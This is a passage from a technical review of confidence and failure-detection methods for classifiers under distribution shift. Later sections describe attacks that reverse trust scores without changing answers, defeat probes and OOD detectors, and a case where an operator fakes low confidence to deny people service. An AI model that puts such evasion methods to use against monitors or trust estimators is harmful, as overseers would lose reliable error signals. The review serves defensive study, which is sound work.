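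The benchmark tests ConfidNet only with convolutional classifiers, although the transformers were more accurate on most of the datasets. It also includes no estimator trained on attacked inputs or against an opposing network. ObsNet, ConDA and SAFE score pixels or boxes instead of whole images, and SuperMentor is newer than the benchmark. The evidence on whether adversarial supervision still helps when the data change therefore comes from separate studies. For example, training on attacked inputs improved ObsNet less on real photographs than on scenes with pasted animals.

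### Does a different measure change the result?

All of these comparisons use AURC, which Traub and colleagues criticize for giving too much weight to a few very confident errors. They rescored the same benchmark with AUGRC, their replacement. The table gives AUGRC multiplied by 1,000 for some of the shifts, along with each score's rank among the 13 methods under both measures:

| Training and test images | Softmax AUGRC | ConfidNet AUGRC | Softmax rank, AURC → AUGRC | ConfidNet rank, AURC → AUGRC |
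|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, new sites | 91.3 | 86.1 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| iWildCam, sub-class shift | 55.0 | 91.2 | 4 → 2 | 13 → 13 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 187 | 192 | 7 → 7 | 10 → 10 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 67.9 | 65.4 | 11 → 11 | 8 → 8 |
| CIFAR-10, classes from CIFAR-100 | 166 | 165 | 5 → 6 | 9 → 4 |

ConfidNet's rank changes most in the last row, from ninth to fourth, but the methods there are so close that its AUGRC differs from softmax confidence's by less than 1%. Traub and colleagues reach the same main conclusion, that no method consistently beats softmax confidence, though averaging over dropout runs improves it in most settings.

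The comparison on iWildCam is not quite fair to ConfidNet. Traub and colleagues decided separately for each score whether to train the classifier with dropout, and on iWildCam they used dropout for ConfidNet but not for softmax confidence. Some of the large gap may therefore come from the difference in classifiers.

AUGRC also makes it possible to estimate how much the ranking itself deteriorates. It depends only on accuracy and AUROC, so the formula can be solved for AUROC:

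AUROC = 1 − (AUGRC − ½ × (1 − accuracy)²) / (accuracy × (1 − accuracy))

On tissue from new sites, accuracy is 0.739 and the AUGRC of softmax confidence is 0.0913. Together, these give an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.89 on familiar tissue. The same calculation for ConfidNet gives about 0.73 on new sites and 0.95 on familiar tissue, assuming its classifier was equally accurate. These values are rough because the published figures are averages over runs. They suggest that both scores get much worse at a new hospital, and that ConfidNet's lead shrinks from about 0.07 to 0.03.

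### How much does corruption hurt the ranking?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, measured AUROC directly on clean and corrupted images. They used the same 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths and averaged over all 75 combinations. The table gives AUROC in percent for softmax confidence after ordinary training and after "flat" training, their own method:

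| Images and network | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, corrupted | Flat, clean | Flat, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.1 | 79.9 | 94.1 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.1 | 83.3 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.9 | 77.4 | 87.4 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 88.5 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 82.7 |

Image corruption lowers the AUROC of softmax confidence by 7 to 10 points for models trained in the ordinary way. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, a random wrong answer gets higher confidence than a random right one about 20% of the time on corrupted images, twice as often as on clean ones. At the threshold that accepts 95% of right answers, the share of wrong answers accepted rises from 43% to 70%.

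Flat training looks for weights that can change a little without making the primary model much worse. At each step, it finds the small change in the weights that increases the loss most, like an attack on the weights instead of the image, then updates the network using the gradient at the changed weights. Late in training, it also averages the weights from several steps. Zhu and colleagues reason that a right answer that stays right under such changes is further from the decision boundary, which should widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

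The method reduces the damage from corruption only slightly. Most of its advantage on corrupted images also appears on clean ones. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the flat network ranks its answers less well on corrupted images than the ordinary network does on clean ones. Flat training also requires retraining the primary model, so it can't provide a score for a model that is already trained and can't be changed.

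None of these results come from a second network tested on corrupted images. Zhu and colleagues compared their method, flat training, with a second network, ConfidNet, only on clean images. With a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, flat training had an AUROC of 93.6% and ConfidNet had 92.1%.

They also found that many methods designed for OOD detection or calibration make the ranking worse for ordinary errors. OOD detection methods, for instance, tend to lower the confidence of correct answers on familiar images. An engineer who adds such a method to protect against new classes may therefore catch fewer ordinary errors.

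### Adding a second score to softmax confidence

CANARY, the method in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, supplements softmax confidence with a second score, the measure described earlier of how unusual an image's features are for the predicted class. CANARY doesn't train on failures.

CANARY turns both scores into percentiles. The softmax percentile, m, is the share of correctly classified held-out images with lower confidence. The feature percentile, r, is the share whose features are more unusual. The combined score is

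w × ln m + (1 − w) × ln r

where the weight w comes from held-out images with labels. Suppose two images both have a softmax percentile of 0.5, but their feature percentiles are 0.6 and 0.01. With w = 0.7, the first scores −0.64 and the second −1.87, so the second is much less trusted, although softmax confidence would have ranked them equally. With w = 0.95, the scores are −0.68 and −0.89, and unusual features matter far less.

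The researchers tested CANARY on five ImageNet classifiers under 77 shifts each, which makes 385 settings. Judged by excess AURC, it matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of them. It did so in 379 by AUROC, and its largest loss was only 0.0002. Here are the average AUROCs over the 77 shifts for three of the classifiers:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
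| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

CANARY is consistent, but its average gains are small, from 0.001 to 0.009. They are largest where softmax confidence is weakest. Its weight on softmax confidence was as high as 0.95 for the classifiers with the best softmax ranking and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4. Much of its reliability comes from this weighting, which keeps it close to softmax confidence when the features add little. Methods that use only features can't fall back on softmax confidence this way, and in its worst setting, Trust Score's AUROC was 0.13 below that of softmax confidence.

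The count of 382 also makes the test look broader than it is, because 75 of the 77 shifts for each classifier are artificial corruptions. The two natural shifts are ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for image classifiers, and ImageNet-R, which shows objects in forms such as drawings. CANARY's gains were largest on these two sets and on ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs, so the results on natural shifts do support it.

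CANARY can't detect an error if the image's features are typical of the wrong class, as when a dye makes a tumor look like healthy tissue. It also hasn't been shown to beat a trained trust estimator, because none of the 19 methods in the comparison trains a second network on the primary model's errors.

### Why can a score rise when detection gets worse?

Some measures improve under a shift even though the trust score has become less useful. Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) give a clear example in *FSNet*. They trained a segmentation network and a failure detector on street scenes from Cityscapes, then tested both on Cityscapes and two other collections of real street scenes, BDD100K and Mapillary. The failure detector receives the image, the segmentation network's outputs and its internal features. It learns from a right-or-wrong label for every pixel, with extra weight on errors.

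The table gives their results for a segmentation network called FCN8, in percent. AUPR treats errors as the targets.

| Method | AUPR, Cityscapes | AUPR, BDD100K | AUROC, Cityscapes | AUROC, BDD100K | AUROC, Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 50.3 | 60.4 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 82.5 |
| Second network trained on TCP | 48.5 | 58.0 | 90.3 | 70.8 | 81.8 |
| SynthCP | 55.5 | 62.8 | 92.9 | 76.6 | 82.2 |
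| FSNet | 67.8 | 72.3 | 94.4 | 83.2 | 87.8 |

Every method has a higher AUPR for detecting errors on BDD100K than on Cityscapes, but a lower AUROC. AUROC falls by 11 points for FSNet and by about 20 for the network trained on TCP. FSNet's FPR95 rises from 21.5% to 51.8%.

AUPR is higher on BDD100K because the segmentation network makes more mistakes there. Precision and AUPR both rise when wrong pixels become more common. Rahman and colleagues attribute the higher AUPR to these extra errors, but they describe it as better performance by the failure detector.

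A detector's precision can rise after a shift even if the detector gets worse, because more of the pixels are wrong. For example, suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong pixels and 10% of right ones. If 5% of all pixels are wrong, it correctly flags 4% of all pixels and wrongly flags 9.5%, so its precision is 4 / 13.5, or 30%. If 30% of pixels are wrong after the shift, and the detector still flags 80% of them but now flags 20% of the right ones, it correctly flags 24% of all pixels and wrongly flags 14%. Its precision is then 24 / 38, or 63%. The AUPR of a random ranking also rises, since it is about equal to the error rate.

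AUPR is still useful for comparing methods on the same errors, but comparing AUPR between an old dataset and a new one requires knowing how the error rate changed.

FSNet's AUROC results are encouraging for learned estimators. FSNet beats softmax confidence by 3 points on Cityscapes, 8 on BDD100K and 5 on Mapillary, so its lead grows under both natural shifts. With a second segmentation network, DeepLabV2, the lead grows from 2 points to about 10. The network trained on TCP, however, does worse than softmax confidence on all three datasets.

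Access to the segmentation network's features explains part of the difference. Without them, FSNet's AUROC with FCN8 on BDD100K falls from 83.2% to 78.3%. The amount of training data seems less important, since training on only a fifth of the Cityscapes images gives 83.1%. The comparison calls for some caution because the failure detector trains jointly with the segmentation network. That network's errors may therefore differ from those of the network used with the other methods, although overall segmentation quality was similar. The benefit might also be smaller if the primary model is frozen.

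Of the methods compared, SynthCP comes closest to adversarial supervision. Its generator, trained against a discriminator, rebuilds the image from the predicted label map, and a second component compares the rebuilt image with the original. SynthCP beats softmax confidence by 1.4 points on Cityscapes and 1.5 on BDD100K but is slightly behind on Mapillary. These results don't suggest that an opposing network makes a trust score especially robust to natural shifts.

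### What have recent tests found?

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images under shifts such as cloud and motion blur. On average across 15 models, 9.9% of test images were ones the model got wrong with high confidence after its internal representation of the image had changed a lot. A system that hands over low-confidence answers would accept these errors. The models' confidence was informative on clean images, but under the shifts it wasn't reliable enough for deciding what to hand over. A second network that reads internal features could help here, but the experiment doesn't test one.

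The size of a change in the data may be a poor guide to how much less a model should be trusted. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this on data from the COVID-19 period. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, and chooses the size of the set so that it contains the correct label with a stated probability. This guarantee can fail when the data change. Three standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal had almost no relation to how badly the guarantee failed (a correlation of at most 0.19). Retraining every three months helped in some of the tasks with severe failures, but in one of them it raised the share of sets containing the correct label only from 0% to 2.2%.

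The most direct recent evidence for a learned estimator comes from language models. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained small probes to detect, from a model's internal activity, when it had mixed up facts in its prompt. The researchers then froze the probes and changed the vocabulary, the irrelevant text around the facts or the amount of competing information. The probes still detected mix-ups better than the model's own confidence did on all six models under each change, and on five of the six when two changes were combined. The researchers designed these changes themselves, which makes them a milder test than data from a new hospital or city.

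### Why no estimator can guarantee its scores on new data

Even an ideal estimator can't be safe under every possible shift without labels from the new data. Suppose a clinic's classifier labels an image "tumor" if it contains dark patches and "healthy" otherwise. In 1,000 labeled images from an old hospital, 600 have patches and 400 don't. The classifier is right on 450 of the images with patches (75%) and 350 of those without (88%). An estimator trained on these images will therefore rate "healthy" as more trustworthy than "tumor".

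A new hospital sends 1,000 unlabeled images, of which 840 have patches. There are at least two explanations. The patches may mean the same as before but have become more common, perhaps because this hospital examines older patients. Or tumors may look the same as before but have become more common, so that 900 of the 1,000 samples contain one. The images are identical in both cases, but the labels are not:

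| | Old hospital | New hospital, patches mean the same | New hospital, more tumors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with patches | 600 | 840 | 840 |
| Right answers on these | 450 (75%) | 630 (75%) | 810 (96%) |
| Images without patches | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Right answers on these | 350 (88%) | 140 (88%) | 70 (44%) |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 77% | 88% |

If patches mean the same as before, the estimator's ranking is still correct. If tumors are more common, the ranking is backward, because "healthy" is now wrong more often than not but still gets the higher score. More unlabeled images wouldn't help, because the images would be the same under both explanations.

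Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, no one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without an assumption about the shift. That assumption must determine how the new inputs relate to their labels. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

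For two classes, a simple worst case is that all the correct labels in a set of new images are swapped. This reverses which of the model's predictions are right, but the estimator's scores stay the same because the images haven't changed. An AUROC of 0.9 therefore becomes 0.1. If any labeling is possible, no estimator can guarantee an AUROC above 0.5. A system could still guarantee that it accepts no errors, but only by rejecting every image.

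The two explanations in the hospital example correspond to two standard assumptions. Under covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes but their relation to the labels doesn't, and the new inputs must resemble some of the old ones. Under label shift, the frequency of the classes changes but each class looks the same as before. Either assumption lets an engineer correct the estimates by reweighting the old examples. But unlabeled data may fit both assumptions, as they do here.

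Garg and colleagues' own method also depends on an assumption, which is that a confidence threshold chosen on old data still works on new data. The method sets the threshold so that the share of old images below it equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 6% of old images, 6% of them fall below the threshold. If 20% of new images fall below it, the estimated error rate is 20%. In their experiments, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But in the hospital example, the method would give the same estimate under both explanations, so it would be wrong under at least one.

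Rosenfeld and Garg point out that anyone using such a method assumes that whatever made it work in past tests will hold for future shifts. ConDA relies on this kind of assumption when it trains confidence maps to look alike in both settings.

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) makes a weaker assumption. It allows the labels and a few features to change together, as long as the remaining features keep the same relation to them. Unlabeled data can then be enough to identify the shift, if the remaining features differ enough between cases.

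The problem remains when a model gives a set of labels instead of one answer. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers sets that should contain the correct label at a chosen rate for every class. If a rare tumor might occur among a group of unfamiliar images, a safe method has to list it for nearly all the images. If the tumor doesn't occur there, listing it only makes the sets less useful.

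A small number of new labels can show how the data have changed when unlabeled images can't. In the hospital example, a pathologist could check 50 of the new images without patches. The classifier would be right on about 44 of them if patches mean the same as before, and on about 22 if tumors have become more common.

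## Can the trust estimate itself be attacked, and can it be defended?

ObsNet and SuperMentor train on attacked inputs, but those attacks target only the primary model. An attacker who knows about the second network can look for changes to the input that fool both networks at once, and this training doesn't prepare the second network for such attacks.

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested OSAD, which combines a classifier trained on attacked images with a detector for unfamiliar classes. Without an attack, the detector's AUROC was 0.83.

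| Measure | Attack on the classifier | Attack on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 41.9% | 77.7% |
| Detector AUROC | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The attack on the classifier hardly affected the detector, but the attack on the detector reduced its performance close to chance. A test that used only the first attack would therefore make the detector look robust.

An attacker may want to raise the score of a wrong answer so that the system accepts it, or lower the scores of right answers so that the clinic's pathologist gets more cases than anyone could check. Neither goal requires changing the primary model's answers.

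### Reversing the ranking without changing the answers

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents an attack that makes a classifier less confident in its right answers and more confident in its wrong ones. The attack doesn't change any of the answers, so monitoring accuracy alone would not detect it.

The table gives AURC on ImageNet, multiplied by 1,000. The attack could change each color value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, a little more than 1/255.

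| Confidence score | No attack | Attacker sees only labels | Attacker has full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ResNet50 | 70 | 437 | 555 |
| Softmax, EfficientNet-B0 | 69 | 185 | 553 |
| Average softmax of five ResNet50 networks | 64 | 182 to 279 | 523 |

With full access, the attack made AURC seven to eight times worse for all five single classifiers in the study, which is about as bad as a ranking can get. EfficientNet-B0, for example, gets 22.3% of the images wrong. If all its errors ranked above all its right answers, selective risk would be 1 up to a coverage of 0.223, and 0.223 divided by coverage after that. AURC, the average of this risk over coverage, would be 0.223 × (1 + ln(1/0.223)), or 0.558. The attack reached 0.553, so almost all of the model's most trusted fifth of answers would be wrong.

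SelectiveNet, which trains a rejection output together with the classifier, was also vulnerable. For one version trained on CIFAR-10, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.7% to 7.7% when the attack targeted the rejection output, and to 8.3% when it targeted softmax confidence instead. An attacker may therefore not need to target the rejection output directly, at least when that output shares features with the classifier.

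Galil and El-Yaniv also tested an EfficientNet-B0 trained on attacked images and found no significant protection. At the attack size in the table, its AURC was 570, no better than the ordinary network's. But at a tenth of that size, its AURC was 145, compared with 292 for the ordinary network, so the training did help against very small changes.

The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker has to know which answers are right, or have another model that can make a good guess. But some attackers wouldn't care about correctness. Someone trying to bankrupt a lender, for example, could raise the confidence of every loan approval.

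### Can the second network learn to resist?

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tried training the estimator against attacks on itself. Their primary models answer questions about images. They tested four models on three sets of questions, with seven confidence scores for each combination. Some of these scores come from probes, small networks that take a frozen model's internal activity as input, much as ConfidNet does.

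Their attacks could change each color value by at most 8/255 and had to leave the model's answer unchanged. Before the attack, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and questions. Afterward it was never above 0.09. An attacker who didn't know which answers were right could use the model's own confidence as a guide. For the two scores the researchers could test this way, the attack still pushed the median below chance, to between 0.29 and 0.44.

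They then trained new probes to give stable scores under attack. On one combination of model and questions, a probe with light training of this kind had an AUROC of 0.87 on clean images and 0.06 under attack. Stronger training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.39 but lowered it on clean images to 0.63. The best AUROC under attack for any probe trained this way was 0.54, barely better than chance.

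A probe can't change the features it reads, so it can become more stable only by ignoring the features the attack can move, which also carry much of the information about errors. This is a serious problem for any trust estimator attached to a frozen model. The experiments don't show whether retraining the primary model as well would solve it.

A separately trained model can also check the answer, using the image and the question. This verifier's AUROC depended on how much access the attacker had to it:

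| Attacker's access to the verifier | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.66 |
| None (the attack targets only the primary model) | 0.57 |
| Accept-or-reject decisions | 0.60 |
| Scores | 0.48 |
| Full access | 0.29 |

A verifier therefore helps mainly when the attacker can't access it. An engineer could keep its weights secret and return only its decisions, but this verifier was weak even without an attack.

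An attack on the trust estimate can make a system that uses it to accept answers or abstain less reliable than one that accepts every answer. In one test, half of the primary model's answers were wrong. Without an attack, 74% of the answers that the system accepted were right. Under attack, only 18% were.

These attacks need full access to the primary model and control of the image. Resaving the image as a low-quality JPEG reduced how far the attacker could move a score by between a quarter and two thirds. When the models gave long answers, probes on two of the four models stayed above chance, with AUROCs of about 0.6, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues couldn't explain why those two did.

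### Why do detectors look safer than they are?

Earlier methods for detecting attacked inputs had the same problem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten of them and found ways around all ten. Many failed even against an attacker who didn't know which method was in use.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in OOD detection five years later. They allowed changes of up to 8/255 and aimed the attack at the detector, making familiar images look unfamiliar and the reverse. These are AUROCs for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight sources of unfamiliar images:

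| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance, ordinary ViT | 0.995 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| ALOE, trained on attacked images of both kinds | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| ATD | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The detector that performed best without an attack had its ranking completely reversed under attack. Every earlier method, including those designed to resist attacks, also fell below 0.5 when the attack covered both kinds of image.

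ATD is the researchers' own method, and it uses two forms of adversarial supervision. A generator produces artificial features of unfamiliar images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from the features of familiar ones. The discriminator also trains on attacked versions of real images. It gets its image features from a classifier trained to resist attacks. When the features came from an ordinary classifier instead, ATD's AUROC was only 0.03 with both familiar and unfamiliar images attacked. This agrees with the results for probes, since an estimator can't easily be more robust than the features it uses.

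ATD succeeds only partly. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUROC under the full attack was 0.55. It also detects only unfamiliar images, not the primary model's mistakes on familiar ones.

### How hard is robust detection?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that rejecting an attacked image is, in one important sense, nearly as hard as classifying it correctly.

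Consider a system that either labels an image or rejects it. Call it robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. Such a system can be turned into a classifier that never needs to reject and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. If the system labels the image, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search for any image within ε/2 that it accepts, and return the label of that one.

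Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The search always finds an image the system accepts, because the original is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the attacked image. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the attacked image, so it is within ε of the original. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of the original, so the returned label is correct.

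Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 gets a different label. Suppose it accepted an attacked image at distance ε with a wrong label. Then every image within ε/2 of the attacked image would get the same wrong label, including the one halfway to the original. But the classifier labels that image correctly, because it is within ε/2 of the original, so this can't happen. If computing time doesn't matter, the option to reject therefore doubles the size of attack that a system can withstand.

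The theorem can be used to check claims about detectors. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to achieve 75% robust accuracy against attacks of size 2.9, measured as the straight-line distance between images. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against attacks of size 1.45, but the best known classifier managed only 30% at that size. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any then known. Most of the detectors' designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of them.

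The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. The search in the second step may take far too long to run, so an efficient robust detector could exist without an efficient robust classifier. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because the evidence suggests that the amount of training data limits robustness more than computing power does. The proof also needs a proper measure of distance, so it doesn't cover attacks that place a conspicuous patch somewhere in the image.

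The theorem also doesn't limit how well a trust estimator can predict ordinary errors. Its standard is too low for a trust estimator, because it counts every rejection of an altered image as a success, even if the primary model's answer was right. A system could meet this standard and still let an attacker flood the pathologist with cases that didn't need checking.

### Rectified rejection

If an estimator on frozen features is hard to protect, engineers can train the classifier and the estimator together. Pang, Zhang and colleagues do this in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2022) by adding a second output head to a classifier during adversarial training.

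Let p be the softmax confidence and A the second head's output, a number between 0 and 1. The trust score, called rectified confidence, is

R = p × A

The ideal value of A is TCP/p, which makes R equal to TCP. The second head therefore only has to learn a correction to p, which is 1 for right answers and smaller for wrong ones. The two heads share the rest of the network and train on the same attacked images. The second head's loss is the cross-entropy between R and TCP, with TCP held fixed so that the network can't reduce the loss by changing the target.

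TCP by itself can rank a wrong answer above a right one, but not if the system first rejects every answer with a softmax confidence of 1/2 or less. For the remaining answers:

- If the answer is right, the predicted class is the correct class. TCP equals p, so it is above 1/2.
- If the answer is wrong, the correct class has to share what is left after the predicted class. TCP is at most 1 − p, so it is below 1/2.

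A threshold of 1/2 on TCP then separates right from wrong perfectly, whatever caused the mistakes.

In use, the system has only the estimate R. Suppose the second head's output is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, for some ξ between 0 and 1. The same separation holds for R if the system accepts only answers with p above 1/(2 − ξ):

- For a right answer, the ideal A is 1, so the actual A is at least 1 − ξ/2 = (2 − ξ)/2. Multiplying by p gives an R above 1/2.
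- For a wrong answer, p × A is at most TCP + pξ/2. Since TCP is at most 1 − p, R is at most 1 − p(2 − ξ)/2, which is below 1/2.

For example, an error of up to 0.1 in A gives a ξ of 0.2 and a confidence threshold of 1/1.8, or about 0.56. If an answer with a confidence of 0.6 is right, A is at least 0.9 and R is at least 0.54. If an answer with the same confidence is wrong, its TCP is at most 0.4, so the ideal A is at most 0.67, the actual A is at most 0.77 and R is at most 0.46. As ξ approaches 1, so does the required confidence, and the guarantee covers almost no answers.

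The guarantee depends on the second head staying accurate under attack, and an attacker can try to increase that head's error. Nobody can compute ξ for a new image without its correct label. Pang and colleagues argue that learning A to within ξ/2 is about as hard as classification with 2/ξ classes. For ξ = 0.1 that is 20 classes, so they expect the task to be somewhat harder than CIFAR-10 and easier than CIFAR-100. This rough analogy doesn't guarantee anything about a particular attacked image.

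They also used the true labels to check how many of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images met the theorem's conditions. At the default settings, about 2,700 correctly classified images and only 42 misclassified ones met them. The confidence threshold had already removed nearly all the misclassified images, along with many of the correctly classified ones, so few errors were left for the second head to detect.

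### How much does the second head add?

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with the threshold set to accept 95% of right answers. The attacks change each color value by up to 8/255 and target only the classifier. TRADES is a version of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. CCAT trains the network to be less confident on attacked images.

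| Training | Trust score | Accuracy of accepted answers, clean (%) | Accuracy of accepted answers, attacked (%) | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Softmax confidence | 86.5 | 57.3 | 0.768 |
| Standard adversarial training | Rectified confidence | 86.9 | 58.2 | 0.776 |
| TRADES | Softmax confidence | 86.1 | 57.6 | 0.774 |
| TRADES | Rectified confidence | 86.5 | 58.5 | 0.786 |
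| CCAT | Softmax confidence | 92.4 | 51.7 | 0.637 |
| CCAT | Rectified confidence | 94.1 | 53.9 | 0.662 |

Rectified confidence is better in every comparison, but only by one or two points under attack. In a similar test, the real TCP raised the accuracy of accepted answers to 88.8%, compared with 57.2% for softmax confidence. The second head therefore gains only about one of the roughly 31 points available.

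Even that point may not come from the second head's score. The paper's additional tests appear to include the plain softmax confidence of a classifier trained with the second head. Under attack, 58.5% of the answers accepted using this confidence were correct, compared with 58.4% for rectified confidence. If that reading is right, the joint training improved the classifier's own confidence, and engineers could discard the second head afterward.

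Pang and colleagues tested five attacks that target both heads, and rectified confidence still outperformed the other methods under all of them. In a separate test, they measured the smallest change to an input that made the answer wrong while giving it a trust score above the training median. That change was about 2.6 times as large as the one needed to fool the classifier alone. But a rival method required almost as large a change, so most of this resistance isn't specific to rectified rejection.

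### Does a more robust classifier have more reliable confidence?

Better adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool, but the errors that remain can be harder to spot. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares six existing training methods with a new one, EV-AT.

An EV-AT classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each class. To get probabilities, it adds 1 to each amount and divides by the sum of the results. With three classes, evidence of 7, 0 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while no evidence gives 1/3 each. Training uses attacks designed to shift this evidence, and the loss penalizes any shift. This trains the confidence estimate against attacks on it without a second network.

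The table shows CIFAR-10 results for four of the methods. The last two columns are approximate because they were calculated from the published accuracy and AUGRC, using the formula that relates these to AUROC.

| Training | Accuracy, attacked (%) | AUGRC, attacked (× 100) | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6 | 12.3 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9 | 11.3 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
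| IKL-AT | 56.2 | 11.3 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 55.4 | 10.7 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

IKL-AT is more accurate than standard adversarial training but ranks its answers less well. EV-AT has the best AUGRC because it is nearly as accurate as IKL-AT and ranks its answers nearly as well as standard adversarial training does. Its advantage over standard adversarial training therefore comes from accuracy.

Oddly, every AUROC is higher under attack than on clean images, probably because of the test, AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Pang and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails. The right answers therefore come from unaltered images and the wrong ones from altered images, which makes them easier to separate. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, 84% of accepted answers were right under AutoAttack, but only 58% under an attack that altered every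 image. Sournac and colleagues show that robust accuracy and good ranking are different things, but their main test doesn't show how EV-AT would do against an attack like Galil and El-Yaniv's.

### Checking the answer with a different model

*Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2025) leaves the primary model unchanged and compares its prediction with the output of an auxiliary classifier. If the primary model predicts "airplane" and the auxiliary classifier gives "airplane" a probability of 0.03, the trust score is 0.03. The method needs only the primary model's label, and the auxiliary classifier doesn't have to be trained on errors or attacked images.

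This approach works only if the two models have different weaknesses. When the researchers attacked a convolutional network, another ordinary convolutional network often gave the same wrong class a high probability, but a transformer or an adversarially trained network usually didn't. The researchers chose a large transformer, ViT-L/16, as the auxiliary model.

The table gives AUROC in percent for separating attacked images from normal ones. The first column of results is for an attack on the primary model, and the second is for an attack on both models.

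| Images and training of the primary model | Attack on the primary model | Attack on both models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 98.5 | 58.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 99.7 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 98.5 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 96.2 | 86.0 |

An almost perfect detector becomes nearly useless on CIFAR-10 when the attacker targets both the detector and the primary model. Adversarial training of the primary model prevents much of the damage, perhaps because the attacker then has to fool a more robust network along with the detector. Han and colleagues tried only one attack on both models, so a stronger one might make detection even worse.

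The test used only images that the primary model classified correctly before the attack, so it doesn't measure how well the method finds ordinary mistakes. The auxiliary model is also a complete classifier for the same task, so a clinic, for example, would have to train a second tumor classifier. If the second is more accurate, the clinic might prefer to use it as the primary model.

### When the operator is the attacker

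The company that runs a model can manipulate the model's reported confidence without altering any inputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* considers a company that reports artificially low confidence for certain people, so that the system abstains and denies them a service. Overall accuracy still looks normal, and the abstentions look like caution. The thesis proposes a way to verify that the reported confidence is genuine.

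A trust estimator offers no protection if the company that runs the classifier also runs the estimator. A hospital that rents its classifier could instead train its own estimator on a record of the classifier's right and wrong answers, then look for groups of patients whose cases the classifier hands over much more often than its error rate justifies.

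## Does the approach carry over to language models?

Most users of a leading language model are in the same position as the hospital that rents its classifier. They send a question and get text back, but they can't see the model's internal features or gradients, and often can't see its probabilities.

Language models still guess often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), measured how often models guess when they lack the answer to a factual question. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. These rates aren't comparable with those from before October, when Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy. Only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, got more of the test's questions right than Astra did, so a model can do well on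 the test and still guess often. A good trust score would let a system hold back many of these guesses.

### What free text changes

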